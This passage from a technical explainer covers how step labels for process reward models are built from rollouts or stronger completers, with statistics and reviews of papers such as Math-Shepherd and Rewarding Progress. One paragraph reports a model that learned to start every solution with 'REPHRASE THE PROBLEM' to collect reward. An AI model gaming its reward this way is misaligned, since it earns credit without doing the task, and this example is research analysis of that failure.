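|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

For these two steps, the difference is largest with five rollouts and shrinks toward zero with more. If the success rates were 0.003 and 0.001, the difference would keep growing until about 550 rollouts, so no single number of rollouts suits both easy and difficult problems. A hard label is difficult to interpret unless the developer reports how many rollouts produced it, but Wang and colleagues describe the amount only as "enough iterations".

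For A and B, the formula is the same as for fitted Q-iteration with $n$ candidates because one more step ends the solution, but the methods differ at earlier steps. From C, the step before the choice between A and B, the base model succeeds 20% of the time, so six rollouts give an expected hard label of 0.74. Fitted Q-iteration gave 0.88 with six candidates because it takes a new maximum at every step, whereas the hard label takes one maximum over complete solutions.

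The expected hard label always rises with $q$, so a value model that predicted it perfectly would still rank A above B. But with 32 rollouts the two expected labels differ by only 0.03, so a prediction error of a few hundredths could reverse the order.

### How many rollouts are enough?

With eight rollouts, the standard deviation of a soft label is about 0.16 for A and 0.11 for B. The label can take only nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, so it can't equal 0.30 or 0.10.

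The next table gives the chance that one set of labels ranks the two steps correctly.

| Rollouts per step | Label | A higher | Tie | B higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Soft | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| 8 | Hard | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| 32 | Soft | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 32 | Hard | 3% | 97% | 0% |

Hard labels rarely rank the worse step higher, but they usually give both steps the same label. For this pair, increasing the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 makes the soft labels much more reliable and the hard labels almost useless.

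Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Gate*, a paper on spatial reasoning from video, use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. For $n$ independent rollouts with rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward is within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}}$$

of the Q-value with probability at least $1-\eta$. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 rollouts per step, and an error of at most 0.05 requires 738. With eight rollouts, the formula guarantees only that the error is below 0.48.

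These counts are conservative because the inequality has to hold for every possible $q$. For an error of 0.1, a normal approximation gives about 81 rollouts for A and 35 for B. But the guarantee covers only one step at a time, so a developer would need up to 305 rollouts per step to be 95% confident that all the labels in an 11-step solution are within 0.1 of their true values.

Lin, Bai and colleagues use the estimates to filter out low-value steps. In their bound on the resulting performance, the possible loss from sampling error is proportional to the number of steps and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts per step. A solution twice as long therefore needs four times as many rollouts per step to keep the same bound on this loss.

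In practice, developers often use about eight rollouts per step. A value model can still learn from these noisy labels, because it fits many steps at once and the errors tend to cancel across steps that it treats alike. This works with squared error and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because both are lowest on average when the prediction equals the mean label. But a value model trained on hard labels won't learn Q-values, however many examples it has. With eight rollouts per step, it would learn 0.94 for A and 0.57 for B.

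### Math-Shepherd

Many later projects build on the labelling procedure that Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *MATH-SHEPHERD*. Earlier process reward models typically relied on people to judge each step, which is expensive when the mathematics is difficult. Drawing on Monte Carlo tree search, Wang and colleagues instead defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so a program could label steps using only the known final answers.

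Math-Shepherd trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training sets and sampled 15 solutions per problem from each. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. LLemma-7B, a mathematical language model, then completed each solution eight times from every step. The labels therefore measure LLemma-7B's chance of success. When a different model wrote the solution, that model's chance may differ.

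Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained with hard labels for convenience, because a language model could learn to predict one of two special tokens, for "has potential" and "no potential", without any change to its architecture. They then used the trained model to choose among 256 solutions to each test problem, rating each solution by its lowest step score.

Using a reward model that scored each step to choose among solutions from LLaMA2-70B gave an accuracy of 93.2% on GSM8K, compared with 91.8% for a reward model that scored only whole solutions and 88.0% for a majority vote. On 500 problems from MATH, the accuracies were 44.5%, 40.4% and 39.4%, in the same order. Peiyi Wang and colleagues also used the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%.

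To check the labels, Peiyi Wang and colleagues judged 160 steps from the GSM8K training set by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels agreed with the human judgements. Agreement fell as the number of rollouts increased, which they attribute to false positives, where the completer reaches the right answer despite a wrong step.

This can happen because a step gets a hard label of 1 if any rollout succeeds. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the step has a 19% chance of being labeled 1 after four rollouts, 34% after eight and 81% after 32. A correct step with a 50% success rate already has a 94% chance after four, so further rollouts change the labels of wrong steps much more than those of correct ones.

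Soft labels moved closer to the human judgements as the number of rollouts grew. Peiyi Wang and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy, which penalises a label more the further it is from the human answer. Larger completers also produced better labels by this measure. Even with a 13-billion-parameter completer, hard labels agreed with the human judgements 85% of the time, compared with about 75% for two older automatic methods based on matching steps to a reference solution.

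With 160 steps, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the sample is too small to distinguish 85% from 86%. The completers also had an advantage because their training data included the test questions. When Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-70B on GSM8K without the questions behind the 160 steps, its labels were much worse. A completer may therefore be less than 86% accurate on unfamiliar problems.

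Agreement was much lower in a more recent test on harder problems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with human labels from PRM800K, a large set of judgements on individual steps in solutions to MATH problems. With rollouts from seven Qwen2.5 models, agreement ranged from 61% to 67%. Larger completers had an advantage on GSM8K but not in this test. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematical model with 1.5 billion reached 66%.

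In the Math-Shepherd experiments, soft labels were closer to human judgement than hard labels, but verifiers trained on either kind were about equally accurate. Peiyi Wang and colleagues suggest that the hard labels were already good enough.

### Later comparisons of soft and hard labels

Newer experiments conflict on which label is better. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ran eight completions from each step in solutions to about 500,000 problems. *SCOPE* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) labeled steps by merging equivalent ones from 64 solutions to each problem. *MM-PRM* (2025) used a tree search on school mathematics problems with images.

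All three experiments tested how well the trained model could choose among several solutions. The first two also used ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. All scores in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Test | Hard labels | Soft labels |
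|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Best of 8 solutions, accuracy | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ProcessBench, F1 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Best of 8 solutions, accuracy | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | ProcessBench, F1 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| *MM-PRM* | Best of 16 solutions, accuracy | 34.4 | 43.0 |

Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels performed about as well as soft ones before they filtered their data but clearly better afterwards, both in choosing solutions and on ProcessBench. To filter the data, they asked a language model to judge every step and kept only the solutions for which its judgement and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step. This reduced 3 million examples to 1.5 million.

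The filter probably accounts for part of that advantage. It removed many of the cases in which a hard label differed from the judge's verdict on whether a step was correct, so the remaining hard labels mostly matched correctness. The soft labels were still low for correct steps in difficult problems. Zhang and colleagues regard this as noise because they want a model that detects errors, but the low values are accurate for a developer who wants to predict the base model's chance of success.

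They also tried stricter hard labels, requiring more of the eight completions to succeed before a step counted as correct. Performance fell as the threshold rose from 1/8 to 7/8, so they recommend labeling a step 1 if any completion succeeds. This result, too, depends on the goal of judging correctness and on using eight completions. With hundreds of completions, the same rule would accept many wrong steps from which the model only occasionally recovers.

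Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores of all steps in a solution, which may have put soft labels at a further disadvantage, because value estimates at successive steps aren't separate probabilities that one can multiply. Suppose a correct solution has values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and a wrong one has 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The products are 0.09 and 0.22, so the wrong solution ranks higher even though its final value is much lower. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked significantly better than the product for several models trained on rollout labels.

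This can't be the whole explanation, because soft labels did better than hard ones in *MM-PRM* under all six ways of combining step scores. Summing log-probabilities, which ranks solutions exactly as a product does, solved 42.0% of the problems with soft labels and 36.0% with hard ones. The smallest gap, 37.4% against 36.8%, came from using the lowest step score. With averaged step scores, hard labels barely improved on the 33.9% that the base model solved without any selection. The search ran up to 1,000 rollouts per problem. If many steps received a large number of them, most hard labels would be 1 and contain little information, but the published comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

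The way Xu and colleagues made their labels may also explain the small difference in *SCOPE*. They translated each step into code to recognise equivalent steps, combined the 64 solutions into a tree, and labelled each step by the results of the solutions that passed through it. Merging equivalent steps reduced their number by only about a third, so each remaining step belonged to 1.5 solutions on average. When only one solution passes through a step, the soft and hard labels are identical. Xu and colleagues also kept only problems that the base model solved more than 75% of the time, which leaves little evidence about difficult ones.

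*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) gives another reason to use soft labels. It trains on them with cross-entropy and argues that labels near 0.5 are uncertain and produce smaller gradients, so they correct the model less. But the gradient with respect to the model's raw score is $f - y$, where $f$ is the prediction and $y$ is the label, so a label near 0.5 produces a small gradient only if the prediction is also near 0.5. If the model predicts 0.9, a label of 0.5 produces a gradient of 0.4, four times the size of the gradient from a label of 1. A label of 0.5 also isn't necessarily uncertain. If it comes from a thousand rollouts, it is a precise measurement of a step that succeeds half the time.

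The experiments support using hard labels to find errors when there are few rollouts and a second check on correctness, but they don't show which labels are generally better for choosing solutions. Soft labels are easier to justify statistically as estimates of the base model's Q-values, because only they converge to those values as the number of rollouts grows.

### Labelling every prefix from one solution

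A complete solution by the base model contains one rollout from each of its steps, because the text after a step is a sample of how the model continues from there. The final reward can therefore serve as the label for every step. An 11-step solution yields 11 labels, and the model doesn't have to generate any more text.

Each of these labels is an unbiased estimate of the base model's Q-value if the developer hasn't selected solutions by their outcome. Each estimate comes from a single rollout, so its standard deviation is 0.46 for A and 0.30 for B, nearly three times as large as with eight rollouts. Soft and hard labels are the same when $n$ is 1.

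The 11 labels are also much less informative than 11 separate experiments, because they all repeat one outcome. A mistake in the last line gives the ten good steps before it a label of 0. One solution isn't enough to tell which step changed the chance of success, so the value model has to learn this from many solutions.

Selecting solutions by outcome biases the labels. Suppose that 100 solutions in the running example divide equally between A and B, and that 15 of those through A and 5 of those through B are correct. A developer might keep all 20 correct solutions and a random 20 of the 80 wrong ones to balance the data. The expected success rate among the remaining solutions would be about 0.63 after A and 0.31 after B, instead of 0.30 and 0.10. A would still rank above B, but both rates would overstate how often the base model succeeds.

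The noise is usually greatest early in a solution, when the outcome is still open. Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, trained a value model on labels of this kind for diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in words at scattered positions. They labeled each partly masked text with the outcome of the solution it came from. They evaluated the model's scores by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. On GSM8K, the ROC-AUC was 0.77 for the texts with the fewest masked words and 0.54 for those with the most, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

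Noisy labels can't fully explain this decline, because it persisted when Zhan and colleagues relabelled the texts with fresh rollouts. A heavily masked text may contain too little evidence of how the solution will end. Results for ordinary language models may differ, because their prefixes contain complete early steps but no scattered words from later ones.

According to *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), labels from final outcomes alone use data more efficiently than separate rollouts from each step, but a model learns less accurate values from them. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) compares labels from one continuation per prefix with labels that average 32. It uses the labels to train a small module that selects which unfinished solutions to abandon, then takes a vote among the answers of the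 remaining solutions. Averaging 32 continuations instead of using one raised the accuracy of the vote from 46.67% to 53.33% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 47.98% to 48.48% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the larger gain amounts to two more correct answers. The paper calls the result of a single continuation a "hard label", so its comparison tests the effect of averaging away noise and does not test whether to use the mean or the best of a pool.

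## What changes when a stronger model completes the solution?

The base model writes a solution up to the step that needs a label, and a stronger language model finishes it. Wang and colleagues suggest GPT-4 as the stronger model and use a single completion per step:

$$\hat{y}(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the stronger model's completion of } [s_t; a_t] \text{ reaches the correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

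If μ is the stronger model's policy, this label is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the Q-value $Q^\mu(s_t, a_t)$. As with rollouts, averaging several completions reduces the noise.

Wang and colleagues want to estimate the optimal Q-value, which is the value under an optimal policy. They reason that a stronger model should be closer to such a policy than the base model is. The expected label from the stronger model's completions is never above the optimal Q-value, because no policy can beat the optimal one. But it can be far above the base model's own Q-value, as it is with strong model X after step A.

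### An idea from imitation learning

The approach is older than large language models. Imitation learning trains a policy, the learner, to copy an expert. Many early methods counted every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show the problem with a car near the edge of a cliff. Driving straight off makes the expert easy to copy, because from then on the expert simply goes straight as well. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, instead scores an action by how well the expert does after it:

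1. The learner performs the task up to a random moment. In the first round, the expert does this part too.
2. The program tries an action, and the expert takes over until the end.
3. The program records the total cost from that moment on, which is called the cost-to-go.
4. A new learner trains on all the examples so far to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.
5. The process repeats, and the best learner is kept.

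If the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expert's cost-to-go is one minus its Q-value. AggreVaTe differs from the labelling method above mainly in that it keeps retraining the learner, so its examples come from situations the current learner reaches. In the labelling method, a fixed base model writes the prefixes used to train the value model.

Ross and Bagnell prove that, with enough rounds and data and a suitable training algorithm, the learner's expected cost $J(\hat{\pi})$ satisfies

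$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\mu) + T\epsilon$$

where $J(\mu)$ is the expert's expected cost and $T$ is the number of steps. The term ε measures how much worse the best available learner's actions are than the best possible ones, on average, when the expert finishes the task. With 11 steps and ε = 0.01, the learner would fail at most 11 percentage points more often than the expert.

The bound is of little use when ε is large, which can happen when the expert is much better than any available learner. In another of their driving examples, a short road runs between cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert handles the short road easily, so its cost-to-go is lower on that road. No available learner can stay on the short road, and the trained one eventually drives off it, although it could have reached the goal by the longer road.

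### The case for and against a stronger completer

A stronger completer is most useful when the base model almost always fails. Suppose the base model succeeds with probability 0.003 after one step and 0.001 after another. With eight rollouts from each, there is a 97% chance that all 16 fail and both steps get a label of 0. Telling the steps apart reliably would take about 4,000 rollouts from each, compared with about 20 from each using a stronger model that succeeded with probabilities 0.60 and 0.30.

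But a strong completer can also repair a bad step. In an example from *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the problem is to find two perfect squares that differ by 133 and have the smallest possible sum. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak model continues with this factorisation, gets fractions, and gives a wrong answer. A strong model switches to 19 × 7 when the numbers turn out not to be integers, and reaches the correct answer, 205. The wrong factorisation would then get a label of 1.

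When a stronger model reaches the right answer from a prefix that contains a mistake, a label of 1 is correct for the optimal Q-value, because a correct ending exists. In free text, a model can nearly always write that an earlier line was wrong and start again, so few prefixes rule out a correct answer. The closer the completing model is to optimal, the closer its labels get to 1 for good and bad steps alike.

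A strong completer may also succeed in ways that the base model can't. Suppose one step sets up a clever substitution and another begins a long but routine calculation. The strong model succeeds 95% of the time after the substitution and 80% after the routine step, while the base model succeeds 2% and 40% of the time. A search guided by the strong model's labels would choose the substitution, and the base model would then fail 98% of the time. Sampling more completions from the strong model would only make the search more likely to choose the substitution.

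### How many completions separate two steps?

The number of completions needed to tell A from B depends mainly on how much the completer's success rate differs between them. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the success rates and $n$ the number of completions from each step. The standard error of the estimated difference is the square root of $[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)]/n$. For the true difference to equal two standard errors,

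$$n = \frac{4\,[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

At that point, sampling noise puts the two steps in the wrong order about 2% of the time, if the errors are roughly normal. The last three columns of the table assume one completion per step, as in Wang and colleagues' formula.

| Completer | Difference in success | Completions needed per step | A higher | Tie | B higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
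| Base model | 0.20 | 30 | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| Strong model X | 0.02 | 1,130 | 7% | 89% | 5% |
| Strong model Y | 0.70 | 2 | 72% | 26% | 2% |

X is the strongest of the three models and has the least sampling noise, but it almost always solves the problem, whichever step came first. Telling A from B therefore takes nearly 40 times as many completions with X as with the base model, and each completion also has a higher price. Y succeeds nearly as often as X after A but usually fails after B, so a few completions are enough. The normal approximation is rough for so few completions, but an exact calculation with two per step puts A ahead 89% of the time and B ahead 1% of the time.

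A completer that succeeded 20% of the time after A and 90% after B would also need only two completions. But its labels would consistently rank B higher, although B is the worse step for the base model. A useful completer therefore has to distinguish the steps, and its success rates have to rank them in broadly the same order as the base model's.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, built a method around these two requirements. They call the completer a prover and measure a step by the prover's advantage, $\text{Adv}^\mu(s, a) = Q^\mu(s, a) - V^\mu(s)$. They then add the base model's own Q-value:

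$$\text{score}(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) + \alpha\, \text{Adv}^\mu(s, a)$$

where α sets the weight of the prover's advantage. The first term ties the score to what the base model can do. Setlur and colleagues include it because they want the base model to improve beyond the prover, whereas pure imitation would aim only to match it.

Subtracting $V^\mu(s)$ doesn't change the ranking of A and B, because both steps follow the same prefix. The subtraction matters when a search compares steps from different prefixes. In one of their examples, a step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising prefix, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that ranks steps by Q-value keeps the first and drops the second. The advantage rewards the improvement, so a search that uses it is more likely to keep solutions that start differently.

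The subtraction also prevented a failure in training. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's Q-value instead of its advantage, the model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A prover that solves 94% of problems will still solve about 94% after the model restates the question, so the restatement would receive a reward of about 0.94, and even a perfect step could receive only 0.06 more. Rewarding the advantage would give the restatement about zero.

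The two rewards would lead to the same update if training considered every possible step, because they differ only by a constant added to every step. Real training uses only a sample of steps, so it can reinforce a useless one just because the model happened to write it. Setlur and colleagues say the resulting models produce only rephrasings, but in the four examples they print, the model goes on to attempt the problem and gets one right.

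Setlur and colleagues also explain why the base model shouldn't be its own prover in training. The base model's advantages already determine the expected update from the final reward, so adding them again only makes the update larger. A very weak prover fails from almost any step and a very strong one succeeds from almost any step, so both have advantages close to zero. They call the useful provers in between "complementary".

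### Distinguishing steps and agreeing with the base model

Setlur and colleagues present a theorem about how much one small training update improves the base model. As they explain it, the improvement is at least proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\text{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\text{Adv}^\mu(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\text{Adv}^\mu(s,a)\,\text{Adv}^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

The first term is large when the prover's success rate depends strongly on which step the base model writes. The second is positive when steps that raise the prover's success rate also tend to raise the base model's, and negative when they tend to lower it.

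The proof in the 2024 paper doesn't establish this bound. One line swaps the old and updated policies, which reverses the sign of the expression that follows. The final lines also have a minus sign before the second term, where the line above them has a plus.

A direct calculation for a single prefix shows what the prover contributes. Suppose a small update with learning rate β makes steps with higher scores more likely. Counting only the change in which step the base model picks, its success rate changes by about

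$$\beta\,\Big(\text{Var}_{\pi}\big(\text{Adv}^\pi\big) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\text{Adv}^\pi\,\text{Adv}^\mu\big]\Big)$$

The next table applies this to the running example, with α = 1 and a base model that is equally likely to pick A or B.

| Prover | Success after A | Success after B | Change in success, divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.010 |
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
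| Strong model X | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.011 |
| Strong model Y | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Weak model | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.023 |
| Y with its success rates swapped | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.025 |

X adds almost nothing, while Y more than quadruples the improvement. The weak model succeeds less often than the base model after both steps, but it is still a slightly better prover because its success rates after the two steps are further apart. This supports Setlur and colleagues' claim that a weak prover can improve a stronger base model.

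In the last row, the theorem's expression is +0.09, yet the update would make the base model pick B more often and succeed less, so the bound can't hold for a single choice. A large difference between steps helps only if the prover favours the same steps as the base model. If the prover favours the opposite steps, a large difference makes the update more harmful.

### Best-of-K provers

Setlur and colleagues recommend starting with a best-of-*K* prover, which samples *K* solutions from the base model and returns the best one. If it can always recognise a correct solution, its Q-value is $1 - (1 - Q^\pi(s,a))^K$, the same as the expected hard label with *K* rollouts. It therefore separates A from B better with four solutions than with one, but barely separates them with 32. When the base model rarely succeeds, the best-of-*K* success rate is about *K* times higher. The variance of the advantages,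 which measures how well the prover distinguishes steps, is then about *K*² times higher.

A best-of-*K* prover never reverses the base model's ranking. Its values come from a formula applied to the base model's Q-values, so it requires no new completions but also adds no new information about a step. Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict the base model's Q-values and put its predictions into the formula. The formula magnifies differences among low Q-values, along with any errors in them, and compresses differences among high ones.

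### Tests on a toy task and on Gemma models

The first experiment used a small neural network that wrote sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15. It received a reward only if a hidden sequence appeared in its output. The provers were simple programs with a setting that controlled how strongly they favoured the next correct token. Setlur and colleagues estimated each value from more than 100 rollouts, so errors from a trained value model could not affect the results.

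With a prover of strength 10, a network that started at about strength 5 reached perfect accuracy in 350 training iterations. Training on the final reward alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. Outside that range, the advantages were close to zero on most prefixes, as expected from the argument about weak and strong provers.

The main experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. For each base model, Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 prefixes, estimated each one's value from 20 completions, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to predict these values. They then ran a beam search that kept a fixed number of unfinished solutions, generated three next steps for each, and continued with the highest-scoring results.

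With a best-of-4 prover, the search was more than 8% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model, which scores only finished solutions. These methods differ in both search and scoring, so a beam search that uses only the base model's Q-values is a better baseline for testing the prover. Adding the prover's advantage made that beam search eight times as compute-efficient.

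Setlur and colleagues also varied the prover. For the 2B model, best-of-4 beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32 at every beam size. They then used the three Gemma models as provers for one another:

| Base model | Best prover in the search |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
| Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B |
| Gemma 27B | Gemma 9B |

In the last and most surprising result, a weaker model was a better prover for Gemma 27B than Gemma 27B itself. This fits the idea that a different model can add information the base model lacks. But the experiment included no stronger model, so it doesn't show that a weaker prover would beat a stronger one.

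In a separate experiment, Setlur and colleagues used the combined score as a reward for each step in reinforcement learning. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The original fine-tuned 2B model was the best prover for training both the 2B and the 9B model, whereas in search the 9B prover was best for the 2B model. This difference may be because the base model changes during training. The model in training became stronger than both provers within a few updates, and the 2B model in training soon became a different policy from the original 2B prover.

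### Later challenges

The results with Gemma haven't carried over to every setting. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested the method on a graph problem that the base model could not solve at first. The paper points out that the method still needs early successes, but from the prover, whose advantages are all zero unless some of its own completions succeed. The two provers succeeded often enough to give non-zero advantages for about 50% and 60% of steps. This was still not enough, which the paper attributes to poor alignment between the provers and the model in training.

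Generating the completions also takes a lot of computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards based on the change in success rate across each segment of a solution. After the same number of updates, this model was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on final answers alone. When both had generated the same number of tokens, the model with segment rewards was 14.3 points less accurate, because 91% of its tokens went into completions used only for scoring.

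This comparison doesn't directly test complementary provers, because the rewards measured the model's own progress, which Setlur and colleagues had already argued adds little to the final reward. But it does show why training on fewer samples doesn't necessarily take less computation. At 20 completions per prefix, Setlur and colleagues needed at least six million completions to label the data for each base model. They generated these once and then reused the trained value model, whereas Singh and colleagues generated new completions throughout training.

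### Combining weak and strong completers

When labels are meant to show whether a step is correct, a weak completer may cause errors by failing after a correct step, and a strong one by succeeding after a wrong step. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error on ProcessBench, using completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and eight rollouts per step. They compared the first step from which every rollout failed with the first error marked by people.

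When the completer placed the error too early, it was usually on a problem that it rarely solved from scratch. Where it placed the error too late depended more on the model. A capable Qwen model did so mostly on problems that it usually solved, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its ability to correct errors. A Llama model's late placements were spread more evenly across problems.

*Athena* uses these opposite tendencies to filter the labels. A weak and a strong completer label each step separately, and the method keeps only the labels on which they agree. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this on solutions to 50 PRM800K problems, using eight completions per step and human judgements as the standard.

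| Completers | Accuracy of hard labels |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (weak) | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-7B (weak) | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (strong) | 83.4% |
| Llama-3-70B (strong) | 84.7% |
| Both weak models agree | 82.3% |
| Both strong models agree | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B agree | 94.1% |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B agree | 95.2% |

The gain comes from combining models of different strengths. If Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B made independent errors, the labels they agreed on would be about 95% accurate, close to the observed 94.1%. For the two weak models, independent errors would give about 94% accuracy on agreed labels, but the observed accuracy was 82.3%. Models of similar strength therefore seem to make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is right. Using more than two completers brought no significant improvement.

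The higher accuracy applies only to the labels that remain. If their errors were independent, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B would disagree on about 31% of steps, and the filter would remove all of those steps. The filter can also remove information about value. Suppose steps A and B are both correct, the base model is the weak completer, and X is the strong one. With eight completions each, X almost always gives both steps a hard label of 1, while the base model gives B that label less often than A. The filter therefore removes more of B's labels, but almost all the labels it keeps are 1, so they don't show that A is better for the base model.

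Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the effect on a process reward model by training one on about 5,000 filtered solutions. The reward model chose among eight answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on two sets of visual mathematics problems. A single answer scored 68.1 on MathVista and 36.2 on WeMath, and a majority vote scored 71.6 and 44.7. In the table, "pretrained" means that the reward model first learned to judge whole solutions, and "extra errors" means that its training data included repeated copies of solutions with wrong steps.

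| Training labels | Pretrained | Extra errors | MathVista | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random solutions | No | No | 73.1 | 45.2 |
| 5,000 filtered solutions | No | No | 74.1 | 45.8 |
| 5,000 random solutions | Yes | No | 73.6 | 45.4 |
| 5,000 filtered solutions | Yes | No | 74.8 | 46.2 |
| 5,000 filtered solutions | Yes | Yes | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| 300,000 unfiltered solutions | Yes | Yes | 75.5 | 46.4 |

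Filtering improved the scores by 0.6 to 1.2 points when everything else stayed the same. That is a modest gain for a large improvement in label accuracy, and one point on MathVista is only ten of its 1,000 questions. The stronger result is that 5,000 filtered solutions worked almost as well as 300,000 unfiltered ones.

Ding and colleagues instead tried to correct for the completer's strength by dividing the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. They did this for steps shortly before a detected error. Suppose only the question precedes A and B, and each completer would choose A or B equally often. A's corrected label is then 1 with all three completers, while B's is 0.50 with the base model, 0.99 with X and 0.36 with Y. The correction puts the labels on a more similar scale, but it can't recover the difference between A and B when X's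 success rates for them are nearly equal.

Completers that check their own work make the problem worse. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) notes that their later corrections can make wrong steps look right. When Wang, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, as the strong completer, it labelled more than 98% of steps as correct, compared with about 80% in their ordinary training data. It had only 7 billion parameters, so a model doesn't have to be large to repair most mistakes.

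Xie and colleagues address this by having a language model read each successful completion and check whether it explicitly revises or rejects the step being labelled. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step, even though its final answer is correct. In the problem about perfect squares, the strong model's completion rejects the factors 13 and 10, so it would no longer count as a success for the step that uses them. A completion that used the right factors without mentioning the mistake could still pass the check.

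## Should a label reflect the best continuation or the typical one?

The optimal Q-value of a step is 1 if any correct ending can follow it, and in written reasoning one almost always can. If a solution contains the line 7 × 8 = 54, the next line can correct the product to 56, and everything after that can be right. A continuation could also ignore the earlier work and state the correct answer. As long as the length limit leaves room, the optimal Q-value is 1 whether the step is good, useless or wrong, so it can't help in choosing between steps.

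*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on training process reward models from final answers, treats a solution as correct only if every step is correct, but limits this rule to solutions that never return to earlier steps.

Restricting the maximum to text that the base model could write hardly changes this. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, a language model gives every token some probability, so it could in principle write the correction. The optimal Q-value is informative only where a mistake is irreversible. For example, a line of code that doesn't parse makes the whole program fail, and an agent in WebShop can't continue after buying the wrong product.

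*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a partial response as an average over the base model's continuations. It mentions the maximum over all continuations only in a footnote, to avoid confusing the two. Like this average, the labels in the earlier sections are useful because they estimate something narrower than the optimum.

### What each label estimates

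| Label | What it estimates | Compared with the base model's Q-value | Compared with the optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of rollouts | The base model's chance of success | Unbiased | Too low, unless the base model always succeeds |
| Best of a pool of rollouts | The chance that at least one rollout succeeds | Too high with two or more rollouts | Too low, but close with a large pool |
| Completion by a stronger model | The stronger model's chance of success | Usually too high, but too low where the stronger model does worse | Too low, unless the stronger model always succeeds |
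| Fitted Q-iteration | The value of the best proposed steps, according to the value model | Usually too high with two or more candidates | Too low if good steps are missing, too high if the value model overrates a dead end |

With an exact answer checker, only fitted Q-iteration can give a label above the optimal Q-value, because it relies on predicted scores, while the other methods use the outcomes of finished solutions. Maximisation bias makes these overestimates more likely.

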